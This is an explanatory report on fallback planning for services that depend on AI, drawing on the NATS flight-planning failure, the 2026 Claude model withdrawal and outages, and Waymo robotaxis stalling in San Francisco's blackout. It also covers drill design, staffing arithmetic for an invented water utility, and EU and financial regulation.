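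NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and by 13:00 had cut the limit to 30. The software was working again at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The review panel found no safety incidents that resulted directly from the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total. The fallback had kept aircraft safe at less than a tenth of normal capacity, so NATS would have met a tolerance for safety but badly missed one for continuity.

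The panel asked whether NATS could employ more people. NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff could provide 80% of the software's capacity during the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. It added that manual entry on that scale would introduce more errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that the expansion was not justified, but told NATS to look for smaller improvements.

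The extra staff would cost £10.75 million a year and would pay for themselves if they prevented losses like these once every seven to nine years. The previous major failure that the review mentions was in December 2014, but even 80% capacity would have left some disruption, so cost alone doesn't settle whether to hire them. The stronger argument against a bigger manual team is that people make dangerous mistakes at the speed the service requires, although this relies on NATS's own judgement. NATS would probably gain more from a backup with different software.

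### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

A fallback may also have to last much longer than its designers expected. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from two models it had released three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

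Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Access through the large cloud platforms was to follow as soon as possible, so some customers may have waited longer.

An organisation that had tested Opus 4.8 for its own work could switch to it that Friday evening, but one that had adapted its instructions and checks only to Fable 5 had to redo them over the weekend, without knowing how long it would need the older model.

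Switching to an earlier model from the same supplier doesn't help a customer who can no longer use any of that supplier's models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March 2026. The military had to stop using all of the company's models, and defence contractors could no longer use them on government contracts. Those customers needed a second supplier or a way to do the work without AI.

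### The overlapping outages of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 three large AI suppliers had outages on the same morning. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that several Claude models began returning errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and recovered by 9:16. Grok, made by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), failed at about 6:30 for more than three and a half hours. At 7:43 a routing error at OpenAI began shutting some users out of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a fix at 8:17 but later recorded another period of errors.

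SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners", the companies that rent its machines. Anthropic had earlier announced an agreement to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic attributed its own outage to an infrastructure problem but had not said at the time whether Memphis was involved, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three outages, and the main cloud companies reported no downtime that day.

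OpenAI's account of a routing error doesn't support suggestions on social media that users of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. But such an overload could happen if thousands of organisations name the same second supplier in their plans and all switch to it at once. An operator that depends on a second supplier should therefore pay for reserved capacity.

A company that used Claude with Grok in reserve would have had trouble with both for more than two and a half hours. With ChatGPT in reserve, the overlap would have been at least 34 minutes, although only some requests failed.

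If two suppliers are each out of service for 10 hours a year, at unrelated times, their outages will overlap for an average of 10 × 10 / 8,760 hours a year (there are 8,760 hours in a year), or about 41 seconds. At that rate, 34 minutes of overlap would take about 50 years to accumulate. An overlap of 34 minutes doesn't prove a shared cause, since independent outages must occasionally coincide, and a rare coincidence can easily last half an hour. But a buyer who planned on 41 seconds a year should want much better evidence that the two suppliers are separate. The buyer can ask each supplier which data centres run its models and who owns them.

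An older Claude model would have been less useful in September than in June, because the September errors affected Claude Opus 5 as well as newer versions of Fable and Mythos. All the confirmed outages ended within the water utility's 4-hour tolerance, so a utility that did nothing might have come to no harm, but its staff couldn't have known at 7 a.m. that the service would return by 10. They would have had to start switching at the first alarm, because setting 40 sites by hand takes most of the 4 hours even with a large team.

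### Counting the operators

If the AI fails everywhere, the utility's 6 operators must share 40 sites at 45 minutes each, so some of them must set 7. In general, with N sites, m operators, s minutes per site and a delay of D minutes before the first operator starts work:

Time to restore all sites = D + (N / m, rounded up) × s

The table applies this to the 40 sites. The last column allows an hour for detecting the failure, calling out the operators and getting them to their first site. All the figures are invented.

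| Operators | Most sites for one operator | Time to set all sites | Time including an hour's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 5 hours 15 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 8 | 5 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 10 | 4 | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 14 | 3 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The present team can't meet the 4-hour tolerance even if it starts immediately. Eight operators would meet it only if there were no delay, and ten would finish at exactly 4 hours if everything went well. If a storm kept two of the ten at home, the remaining eight would need 4 hours and 45 minutes.

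These times leave out driving between sites. If each drive takes 15 minutes, ten operators also need 4 hours and 45 minutes, while fourteen finish in 3 hours and 45 minutes. The one-hour delay may also be optimistic. During the air traffic failure, the on-call engineer needed an hour and a half to reach the building, and staff didn't ask the software's manufacturer for help until more than four hours had passed. The manufacturer then found a solution in about 30 minutes.

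The same formula gives the number of sites the utility can safely put on the AI with its current staff. After an hour's delay, each of the 6 operators has time for 4 sites, so the limit is 24 sites, or 18 if the utility allows for driving time.

Hiring enough people for all 40 sites would be expensive, because the utility needs them on every shift. It could instead rely on the simple controllers. If these can hold a safe dose at 30 of the sites, 6 operators need to set the dose at only 10. Each operator then has at most two sites, and the team finishes in 2 hours and 45 minutes, including 15 minutes to drive between sites. But if one fault or one kind of flood water makes the controllers fail everywhere, the team must set the dose at all 40 sites. The utility should therefore calculate the staffing for both cases and decide whether it can accept the second.

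It should also rank sites in advance, with those that have small tanks or vulnerable customers first, because a rule that treats every site alike could leave the most urgent one until last.

Running the sites by hand for weeks may take fewer people than the first few hours do. If each site needs a new setting every 12 hours, operators would have to make 80 settings a day. That would take 60 hours of work, or 80 hours with a 15-minute drive for each setting. Six operators on duty around the clock provide 144 hours a day. They could cover an absence like the 19 days in June if their other work could wait, but they would have little time left for burst mains and repairs. The utility should calculate the staff needed for both the first few hours and the following weeks, since a team large enough for one may be too small for the other.

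### Whether staff can still do the work

All these calculations assume that an operator still needs only 45 minutes after a year of watching the AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that such assumptions are unsafe. The paper is about industrial control rooms, where automation left people to watch the system and take over when it failed.

An operator who takes over from automation needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose what has gone wrong. Bainbridge cites research in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones kept overshooting the target in both directions. Physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so a former expert may overshoot like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal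 operation. Automation also tends to remove the easy parts of a job, leaving people only the difficult ones. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring a process to controlling it.

At a water site where the chlorine sensor responds 5 minutes late, a practised operator waits for the reading. One who is out of practice may raise the dose, see no effect, raise it again and end up with far too much chlorine.

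Some of the few measurements of whether AI has this effect come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

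The researchers analysed 1,443 such examinations by 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

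The study was observational, so other changes at the time could have caused the fall, the most worrying being a heavier workload. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, possibly in part because their results in the first period were unusually good.

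The results with AI raise another doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Unaided skill may have fallen so far that AI only partly made up for it, or something about the patients or the workload may have lowered detection whether or not doctors used AI. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

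A longer study found no general loss of skill. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that 53 doctors performed 4,712 examinations over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve when they worked without AI, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. This study was not randomised either, so its doctors may have improved for reasons unrelated to AI.

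The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. They covered different doctors over very different periods, and a short-term drop in attention could fade as people get used to a tool. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an experiment in which readers of breast X-rays found fewer cancers when they expected a computer's help. If the problem is attention, an operator might recover quickly once she knows the AI is off, but lost skill would take longer to rebuild.

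Neither study shows what happens to people who stop doing the work altogether. The doctors in both kept examining patients without AI, and some may have kept their skills for that reason. An operator who hasn't set a dose by hand for a year is in a much worse position, and a new recruit may never have done it. Bainbridge's argument is still the best guide for these people, although it doesn't quantify how quickly skill declines.

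It is also unclear how much practice preserves a skill. The colonoscopy studies didn't compare doctors who practised often with doctors who practised rarely, so a utility can't use them to set a safe minimum. It has to choose a reasonable amount and measure the result. Suppose it takes two sites off the AI each day, in rotation, and staff set them by hand. That takes an hour and a half of work a day, plus driving, and produces 730 manual settings a year, or about two a month for each of 30 operators.

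For each setting, the utility should record how long it took, how far the residual moved from its target and when the operator had last done a setting. If operators with longer gaps between settings take longer or overshoot more, two settings a month are too few. The settings are done on ordinary working days, so the utility will still need drills to find out how staff perform in an emergency.

Even a modest slowdown would increase the number of operators needed. If setting a site took an hour instead of 45 minutes, ten operators would need 5 hours instead of 4, including the hour's delay. To finish in 4 hours, the utility would need 14 operators, not counting driving time between sites.

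## Testing the fallback under stress

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis there were already designed to treat junctions with dark lights as four-way stops. If a car's software could not determine whether it was safe to proceed, the car sent a request to remote staff for confirmation. This arrangement had worked in smaller outages, but that evening so many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the junctions for an answer.

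### How the queue blocked the streets

Waymo (2026) set out the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Some signals failed as early as noon, and the cars handled them without notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo's own facilities lost power, and the company began calling some cars back. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

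The city's records show problems much earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the police, fire and emergency departments, reports that the first fire crew reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo car to let other crews in. A stalled car later delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo at 5:43 p.m. was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m., one of which lasted 53 minutes.

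Suspending the service didn't clear the streets. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m. At 8:24 p.m., the chief executive wrote that the reported locations were clear and that every car had either pulled over or was heading back, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

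### Whether 1,500 cars stalled

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, a figure that almost certainly counts stops rather than cars. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., but only 829 of its cars drove there during those hours, so at most 829 can have stalled. The company had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

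More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which matches the remaining 4%. Waymo says ordinary congestion, not dark signals, caused some of the stops. It declined to tell the city how long cars had obstructed traffic, so the total does not separate two-minute stops from much longer ones.

Accounts of the cause also differ. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* attributes the trouble to the loss of mobile phone coverage, which cut the cars off from remote staff. Waymo's filing attributes it to the number of requests. Waymo's explanation fits the long waits on the hotline and the delay of several hours before the worst of the trouble, though lost connections may have contributed.

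### The city hall hearing and what has changed since

At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's managers apologised to the city's supervisors and admitted the company had been too hard to reach. They said about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the worldwide fleet at 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when few cars need help at once.

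Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff of a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. A manager told the hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at every dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Marking a region this way is probably a better remedy than hiring more staff, because it removes most of the requests when they would be most numerous.

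California rules adopted in April 2026 require robotaxi companies to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and to direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In May, California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption. They approved Waymo's expansion in August after the company described its response teams and procedures (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

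Other kinds of stress have since stopped the cars. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). The mayor's letter to the state, included in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), cited reports that the manual override for emergency crews had not worked as designed. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in November after cars stopped on flooded streets. Neither event involved a blackout, so neither shows whether the changes made in response to the blackout work.

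### A fallback that works once may fail forty times over

Remote confirmation worked when a few cars requested it at a time, but it failed when hundreds sent requests to the same small group of people at once. Many essential services have a similar weakness that nobody notices on a normal day.

The invented water utility might have one too. Suppose the 45 minutes an operator needs to set a site by hand include a 10-minute call to the duty chemist, who agrees the dose. In a test at one site the chemist answers at once. If the AI fails at all 40 sites, the calls alone take:

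40 × 10 minutes = 400 minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes

The utility would miss its 4-hour tolerance however many operators it hired. Detection and call-out take an hour, leaving 180 minutes, so it would need at least three chemists. It could also follow Waymo's example and remove the calls by letting operators use the dosing table unless the water looks unusual. The utility is unlikely to discover any of this by testing one site, even every week.

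### Five kinds of test

San Francisco has asked the state to make robotaxi companies take part in discussion exercises and, on request, exercises on the road, with requirements that grow with the fleet. An operator can arrange such tests in order of realism, so that it finds the cheap faults before it touches the live service. In each test it should measure as many of these as it can:

- Detection time, from the start of the fault until a person or controller responds to it.
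- Switching time, from detection until the last affected site has a correct dose.
- Backlog, the number of sites, calls or customers still waiting at each moment.
- Errors that staff make while running the fallback.
- Harm to customers or to other work, such as a repair that had to wait.
- Recovery time, until the service is back to normal with nothing left unfinished.

The table gives pass marks for the utility. They come from its impact tolerance, and it should write them down before the test.

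| Test | What it can measure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Estimated switching time and backlog | Every task has a named person, nobody has two tasks at once, and the estimate is under 4 hours |
| Component test | Detection, switching and errors in one part | Every controller leaves the AI within 21 minutes of its last request, and the phone line copes with 40 alarms at once |
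| Announced switch-off | Switching, backlog, errors, harm and recovery | The last site has a correct dose within 3 hours, because staff are already in place |
| Unannounced switch-off | All six | The last site has a correct dose within 4 hours of the first fault |
| Switch-off at peak load with another fault | All six, under the worst conditions the plan covers | The same 4 hours, with the chlorine residual above 0.2 milligrams per litre throughout |

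In a discussion exercise, staff talk through an invented emergency while a leader adds complications. It takes an afternoon and harms nobody. The leader should ask for numbers. If someone at Waymo had asked how many requests would arrive if a third of the city lost power, and how many the staff could answer in a minute, simple arithmetic might have revealed the problem. Discussion also exposes double counting, as when the repair team and the dosing team both plan to use the same van, but it can't show whether people will do what they describe.

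Component tests check one part at a time, such as a backup pump, a controller's timer or the spare laptop that holds the dosing tables. Engineers can repeat these tests often, and they should test each part at the load a real failure would produce, because an emergency hotline that handles one call on a quiet morning may still fail when it gets 31 calls in an evening.

In an announced switch-off, the utility disconnects the AI from the live service at a time everyone knows. It can begin with one site and move to 6, then 24, then all 40. Staff will have reread the instructions and charged their phones, so the results will be better than in an unexpected failure. A short test also makes the fallback look more reliable than it is. Waymo says its cars coped for about five hours on 20 December, so they would have passed a two-hour trial starting at noon.

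In an unannounced switch-off, only the drill's leader and a few safety staff know the date. This lets the utility measure how long people take to notice the fault, believe it and reach the sites. Some drills should imitate silent degradation instead of an outage. Engineers can send dose settings that are slightly too low to the monitoring software while the pumps continue to receive safe ones. The dosing-table alarm described earlier should sound about an hour after the first low setting, and an operator should respond within 15 minutes.

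The most realistic test adds heavy demand and a second fault likely to accompany the first. A test with one car would miss several problems that robotaxis have had in practice. The San Francisco blackout also cut power to Waymo's facilities and raised the number of emergency calls by about 40%, so less help was available when more was needed. On 4 July, tow trucks took hours to reach disabled cars because the trucks were stuck in the same traffic, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. An analysis from Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were also blocking others in December, so staff may have needed to free them in a particular order.

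The second fault can also be worse than anything on record. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should demand some proof, after the blackout, that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A company can simulate some of an earthquake's effects on a test site by cutting its own phone links and closing half its depots.

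### What power companies and hospitals already do

Grid operators have drilled for the loss of their main tools for years. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes their standards, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce. NERC's *EOP-008-2* requires an operator that loses its control centre to have the backup fully running within two hours. It keeps the annual test from the previous version, *Standard EOP-008-1*, which requires the operator to time the changeover and then run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The main and backup arrangements must not depend on each other. In 2025 FERC listed EOP-008-2 among the approved standards, together with EOP-005-3 and EOP-006-3, which deal with restarting a grid after a blackout.

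American hospitals follow the fire-safety standard NFPA 110 for their generators and Medicare's rules for emergency exercises. For patient-record systems, federal privacy rules require a contingency plan and call for periodic tests of it, but set no interval. The government's voluntary SAFER guides recommend an unannounced downtime drill at least once a year.

| What the operator tests | Usual interval in the United States | What the test involves |
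|---|---|---|
| Backup grid control centre | Every year | A timed changeover, then at least 2 hours on the backup |
| Grid restoration plan | Twice a year | A drill, exercise or simulation led by the regional coordinator |
| Generators that can start without the grid | At least once every three calendar years | Starting the unit without outside power |
| Hospital generators | Every month, with a longer test every three years | 30 minutes at 30% or more of rated load, and up to 4 hours in the longer test |
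| Hospital emergency plan | Twice a year | A full-scale or functional exercise, and a second that may be a discussion |
| Patient-record downtime | No fixed interval, yearly in the voluntary guides | Working without the electronic record |

Routine tests find flat batteries and out-of-date phone lists, but a backup can pass them and still fail in the emergency it is meant for. A hospital's monthly test shows that the generator starts and carries a load for half an hour. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Bellevue Hospital in New York had generators on its 13th floor, above the water, but the flood disabled the basement pumps that supplied their fuel. Staff carried fuel up the stairs, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate. A monthly test runs those pumps in a dry basement, so it can't reveal that a flood would disable them.

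In 2023, the backup for Britain's flight-planning system also took over promptly, as a routine switching test would require. To find the backup's fault, NATS would have had to test it with a flight plan that stopped the main system.

### Why 59 drills are needed

Even a realistic drill is only one trial, and the rule for a run without failures applies to drills as it did to the AI's doses. For 95% confidence that the fallback works at least 95% of the time, the number of clean drills, n, must satisfy:

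0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

That means 59 drills without a failure, which would take nearly 15 years at one drill a quarter. If one drill fails, the number required rises to 93. With the yearly test that grid control centres use, 59 drills without a failure would take 59 years.

Four successful drills in a year are weak evidence that the fallback is reliable. They let the utility conclude with 95% confidence only that the fallback works at least 47% of the time. A fallback that fails once in five attempts would pass all four drills about 41% of the time. Continuing the drills for 15 years would not fully solve this, because the utility would replace most of its staff, software and pumps in that time, and the early drills would have tested a fallback that no longer existed.

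### What to do instead of counting

The utility can get many more trials by testing the automatic parts separately. If each of the 40 sites switches to its simple controller for an hour each week, the utility collects 2,080 results a year and exceeds 59 in about ten days. These results can show that individual controllers are reliable, but the utility still needs the larger drills because separate tests can't rule out one fault that stops all 40 controllers on the same day.

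It should also record times instead of just "pass" or "fail". Suppose five full drills take 170, 185, 160, 190 and 175 minutes. The average is 176 minutes and the standard deviation, which measures how much the times vary, is about 12. If drill times follow a bell curve, statisticians can calculate a limit that covers 95% of future drills with 95% confidence:

Limit = average + k × standard deviation = 176 + 4.2 × 12 = about 226 minutes

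The factor k depends on the number of drills and is 4.2 for five. The resulting limit is under the 240 minutes that the utility can tolerate, so five timed drills support much the same statement as 59 drills marked pass or fail. Five are enough only because the calculation assumes that the times follow a bell curve. Five drills can't confirm that assumption, and it doesn't allow for the fallback failing completely. The result also doesn't hold if the drills took place in fine weather and the emergency comes in a storm. The calculation is still useful as a warning, because a limit of 280 minutes would have shown a problem even though every drill had passed.

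The utility can also test the fallback until it fails, which can reveal more than several easy passes. In a simulation or an announced drill, it can switch off more sites, or withdraw more operators, until the team misses its deadline. If the team fails at 30 sites when the staffing formula predicted 40, the formula has left out a bottleneck, such as the chemist's phone.

Small incidents test a fallback without anyone having to stage a drill. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times over four hours on 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout. They spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response, and the mayor had to text the company. The hotline failed under a modest load, and an operator should record such an event as a failure of the fallback, correct the fault and repeat the test.

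Old test results also become less useful as a service grows. Waymo set up its confirmation procedure early in its deployment and says it later had to adapt it to its current scale. The utility should repeat its largest drill whenever it puts more sites on the AI, changes the controllers or loses several experienced operators.

### The danger of live drills

Operators often object that switching off a working system puts customers at risk for the sake of practice. They can point to Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of emergency power. Staff wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could run the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. The test began hours late, after the night shift had taken over. The reactor was unstable, and staff had disabled some of its protections.

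The accident is a strong argument for cancelling a test when conditions change and for leaving every protection switched on. But avoiding live drills also carries a risk, so the accident doesn't settle whether to hold them. The AI will fail one day anyway, possibly at night when two operators are ill. In a drill, the utility can fill its tanks first and restore the AI within minutes.

A rough calculation with invented figures helps to compare the risks. Suppose the utility holds four live drills a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a breach of the tolerance. Suppose also that the AI fails across the network once every two years, and that the fallback would then fail 30% of the time if it had not been drilled and 10% of the time if it had.

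- Without drills: 0.5 × 30% = a 15% chance of a breach each year
- With drills: 0.5 × 10% + 4 × 0.1% = 5.4%

Drills are worthwhile in this case. If the AI failed across the network only once in 100 years, however, they would do more harm than good, because the figure would be 0.5% with drills and 0.3% without them. Whether to run drills therefore depends on how often the fallback is likely to be needed and how much drills improve it. Few operators have measured that improvement.

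Some services shouldn't switch off the live system. An emergency call centre, which can't risk losing a real call, can have half its desks sort recorded calls without the AI while the other desks work as normal. A hospital can block one ward's access to the electronic record while a nurse outside the drill keeps a working screen. An operator that can't restore the AI quickly should use only simulators and component tests until it can.

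### One drill for the water utility

The utility holds this drill only after passing the easier tests. All the figures are invented. The simple controllers can normally hold a safe dose at 30 of the 40 sites, which leaves 10 for the 6 operators on shift to set. For the second fault, the leader disables the controllers at four more sites and tells one operator to stay at home. The five remaining operators must then set 14 sites, so some have three. With an hour's delay, 45 minutes at each site and 15 minutes for each drive between sites, they should finish in 3 hours and 45 minutes.

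The leader chooses a hot weekday, when customers use the most water. The fire service and the health authority know the date, but the operators don't.

- **2 p.m.** The leader checks that the tanks are full, the independent chlorine sensors agree with hand-held tests, and there is no fire, burst main or storm warning. Four reserve operators wait near the sites with the smallest tanks.
- **3 p.m.** An engineer blocks the AI's requests to all 40 sites. The AI continues to run in shadow, so staff can reconnect it at once.
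- **3:21 p.m.** By now the simple controllers should have taken over at 26 sites. The pumps at the other 14 hold their last dose.
- **4 p.m.** The five operators should be starting work at their first sites.
- **6:45 p.m.** The last of the 14 sites should have its new dose. The deadline is 7 p.m.
- **9 a.m. the next day.** The utility returns one site to the AI, then the rest. By then the fallback has run through the evening peak, a change of shift and a second round of manual settings.

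The test excludes the dialysis clinic's separate supply because the utility never approved the AI for use on it. The fixed limits and the safety shutdown stay on at every site.

The drill leader reconnects the AI at any site where two readings in a row fall below 0.25 milligrams per litre, which leaves some time before the residual reaches the minimum of 0.2. A reserve operator then goes to that site. The whole drill ends if a real emergency begins, if staff can no longer see the sensor readings, or if an alarm sounds that nobody can explain. Anyone taking part can stop the drill without first proving that there is danger.

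| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Detection | All 40 controllers leave the AI by 3:21 p.m., and the control room answers the alarm within 15 minutes |
| Switching | The last site has a correct dose by 7 p.m. |
| Backlog | No more than 9 sites are waiting at 5 p.m., and no more than 4 at 6 p.m. |
| Errors | A chemist checking afterwards would change none of the 14 doses by more than 0.1 milligrams per litre |
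| Harm | The residual stays above 0.2 at every site, and no urgent repair waits because of the drill |
| Recovery | By 5 p.m. the next day every site is back on the AI, with no temporary setting or permission left in place |

If the leader had to reconnect the AI at a site, the fallback failed there, even though customers noticed nothing. The fallback also failed if the last dose comes at 7:40 p.m. and the water stays safe throughout, because the pumps happened to be holding a good dose and might not be in a real failure. The utility should then stop using the AI at four of the sites that lack a dependable controller, so that each of the five operators has at most two sites to handle in an emergency. It can return those sites to the AI after it has found the cause of the delay and passed the drill again.

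## What laws and regulators require

The measures described so far go well beyond what most laws require of a water utility. Binding rules on keeping a service running rarely mention AI, and the EU's AI Act contains little on continuity of service. Guidance that covers both is voluntary, including the principles for industrial plants from CISA and its partner agencies, and the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report for financial firms.

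| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | Evidence from the operating environment | Enforced limits | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly suppliers, and operators to a lesser extent | 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Partly | Partly | No |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms | 17 January 2025 | Partly | Partly, through access controls | Yes |
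| UK operational resilience rules | Banks, insurers, payment firms and exchanges | March 2025 in full | For the service, not the AI | No | Yes |
| British nuclear site licence | The licence holder | In force | Yes | Yes | For safety, not for power supply |
| CISA and partners' principles | Nobody | December 2025 | Advised | Advised | Advised |
| NIST's profile for critical infrastructure | Nobody | Planned | Planned | Planned | Fail-safe operation planned |
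| Financial Stability Board's practices | Nobody | Consultation opened June 2026 | Advised | Advised | Advised for the riskiest uses |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act attaches duties to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including use as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Amendments in July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a safety component must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people.

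If the invented utility were in the EU, its dosing AI would probably count as high-risk, because chlorine is added to kill germs. Software that runs the pumps when electricity is cheap probably would not. Even the dosing AI's status is somewhat uncertain, because the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't necessary for it to function. A utility that couldn't treat water without its AI might argue that the AI falls outside this definition, which would mean fewer duties for utilities that depend more on AI. The new wording about dangerous failures makes that argument harder to win.

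Most duties fall on the supplier. It must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance before selling it, and its data must take account of the setting in which customers will use the system. For infrastructure, the supplier assesses its own compliance without an outside examiner. The operator must follow the supplier's instructions, appoint trained people to oversee the AI, monitor the system, and make sure any input data the operator controls are relevant and representative. These duties do not require the operator to run a trial at its own sites.

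The people who oversee the AI must be able to override it by halting it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The preamble also calls, where appropriate, for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Such constraints are close to an enforced limit, but a preamble only guides how the duties are interpreted and creates none of its own.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Suppliers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Both measures are optional, so a supplier can comply without a backup plan. A fail-safe plan could also mean only that the system stops safely, and the article doesn't require anyone to show that a utility can keep treating water without the AI.

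These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028. Orrick cites the difficulty of producing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

The duties do not apply to systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. A private utility that buys its dosing AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without having to meet the duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A buyer that wants the protection sooner can write the same duties into its contract.

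### Rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the computer systems of EU financial firms, whether or not they contain AI. A firm must test its continuity plans at least once a year, and again after a substantive change to the systems behind its critical functions. All but the smallest firms must include a switch from the main equipment to the backup in these tests. A firm also needs a sufficiently tested exit plan for outside suppliers that support critical functions. If a bank's fraud detection depends on a model that another company runs, the bank therefore has to plan for losing that model.

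DORA also requires firms to limit access to only what approved tasks need. Applying this rule to an AI agent's account would limit the agent's authority, but it wouldn't stop the agent from misusing the access it has.

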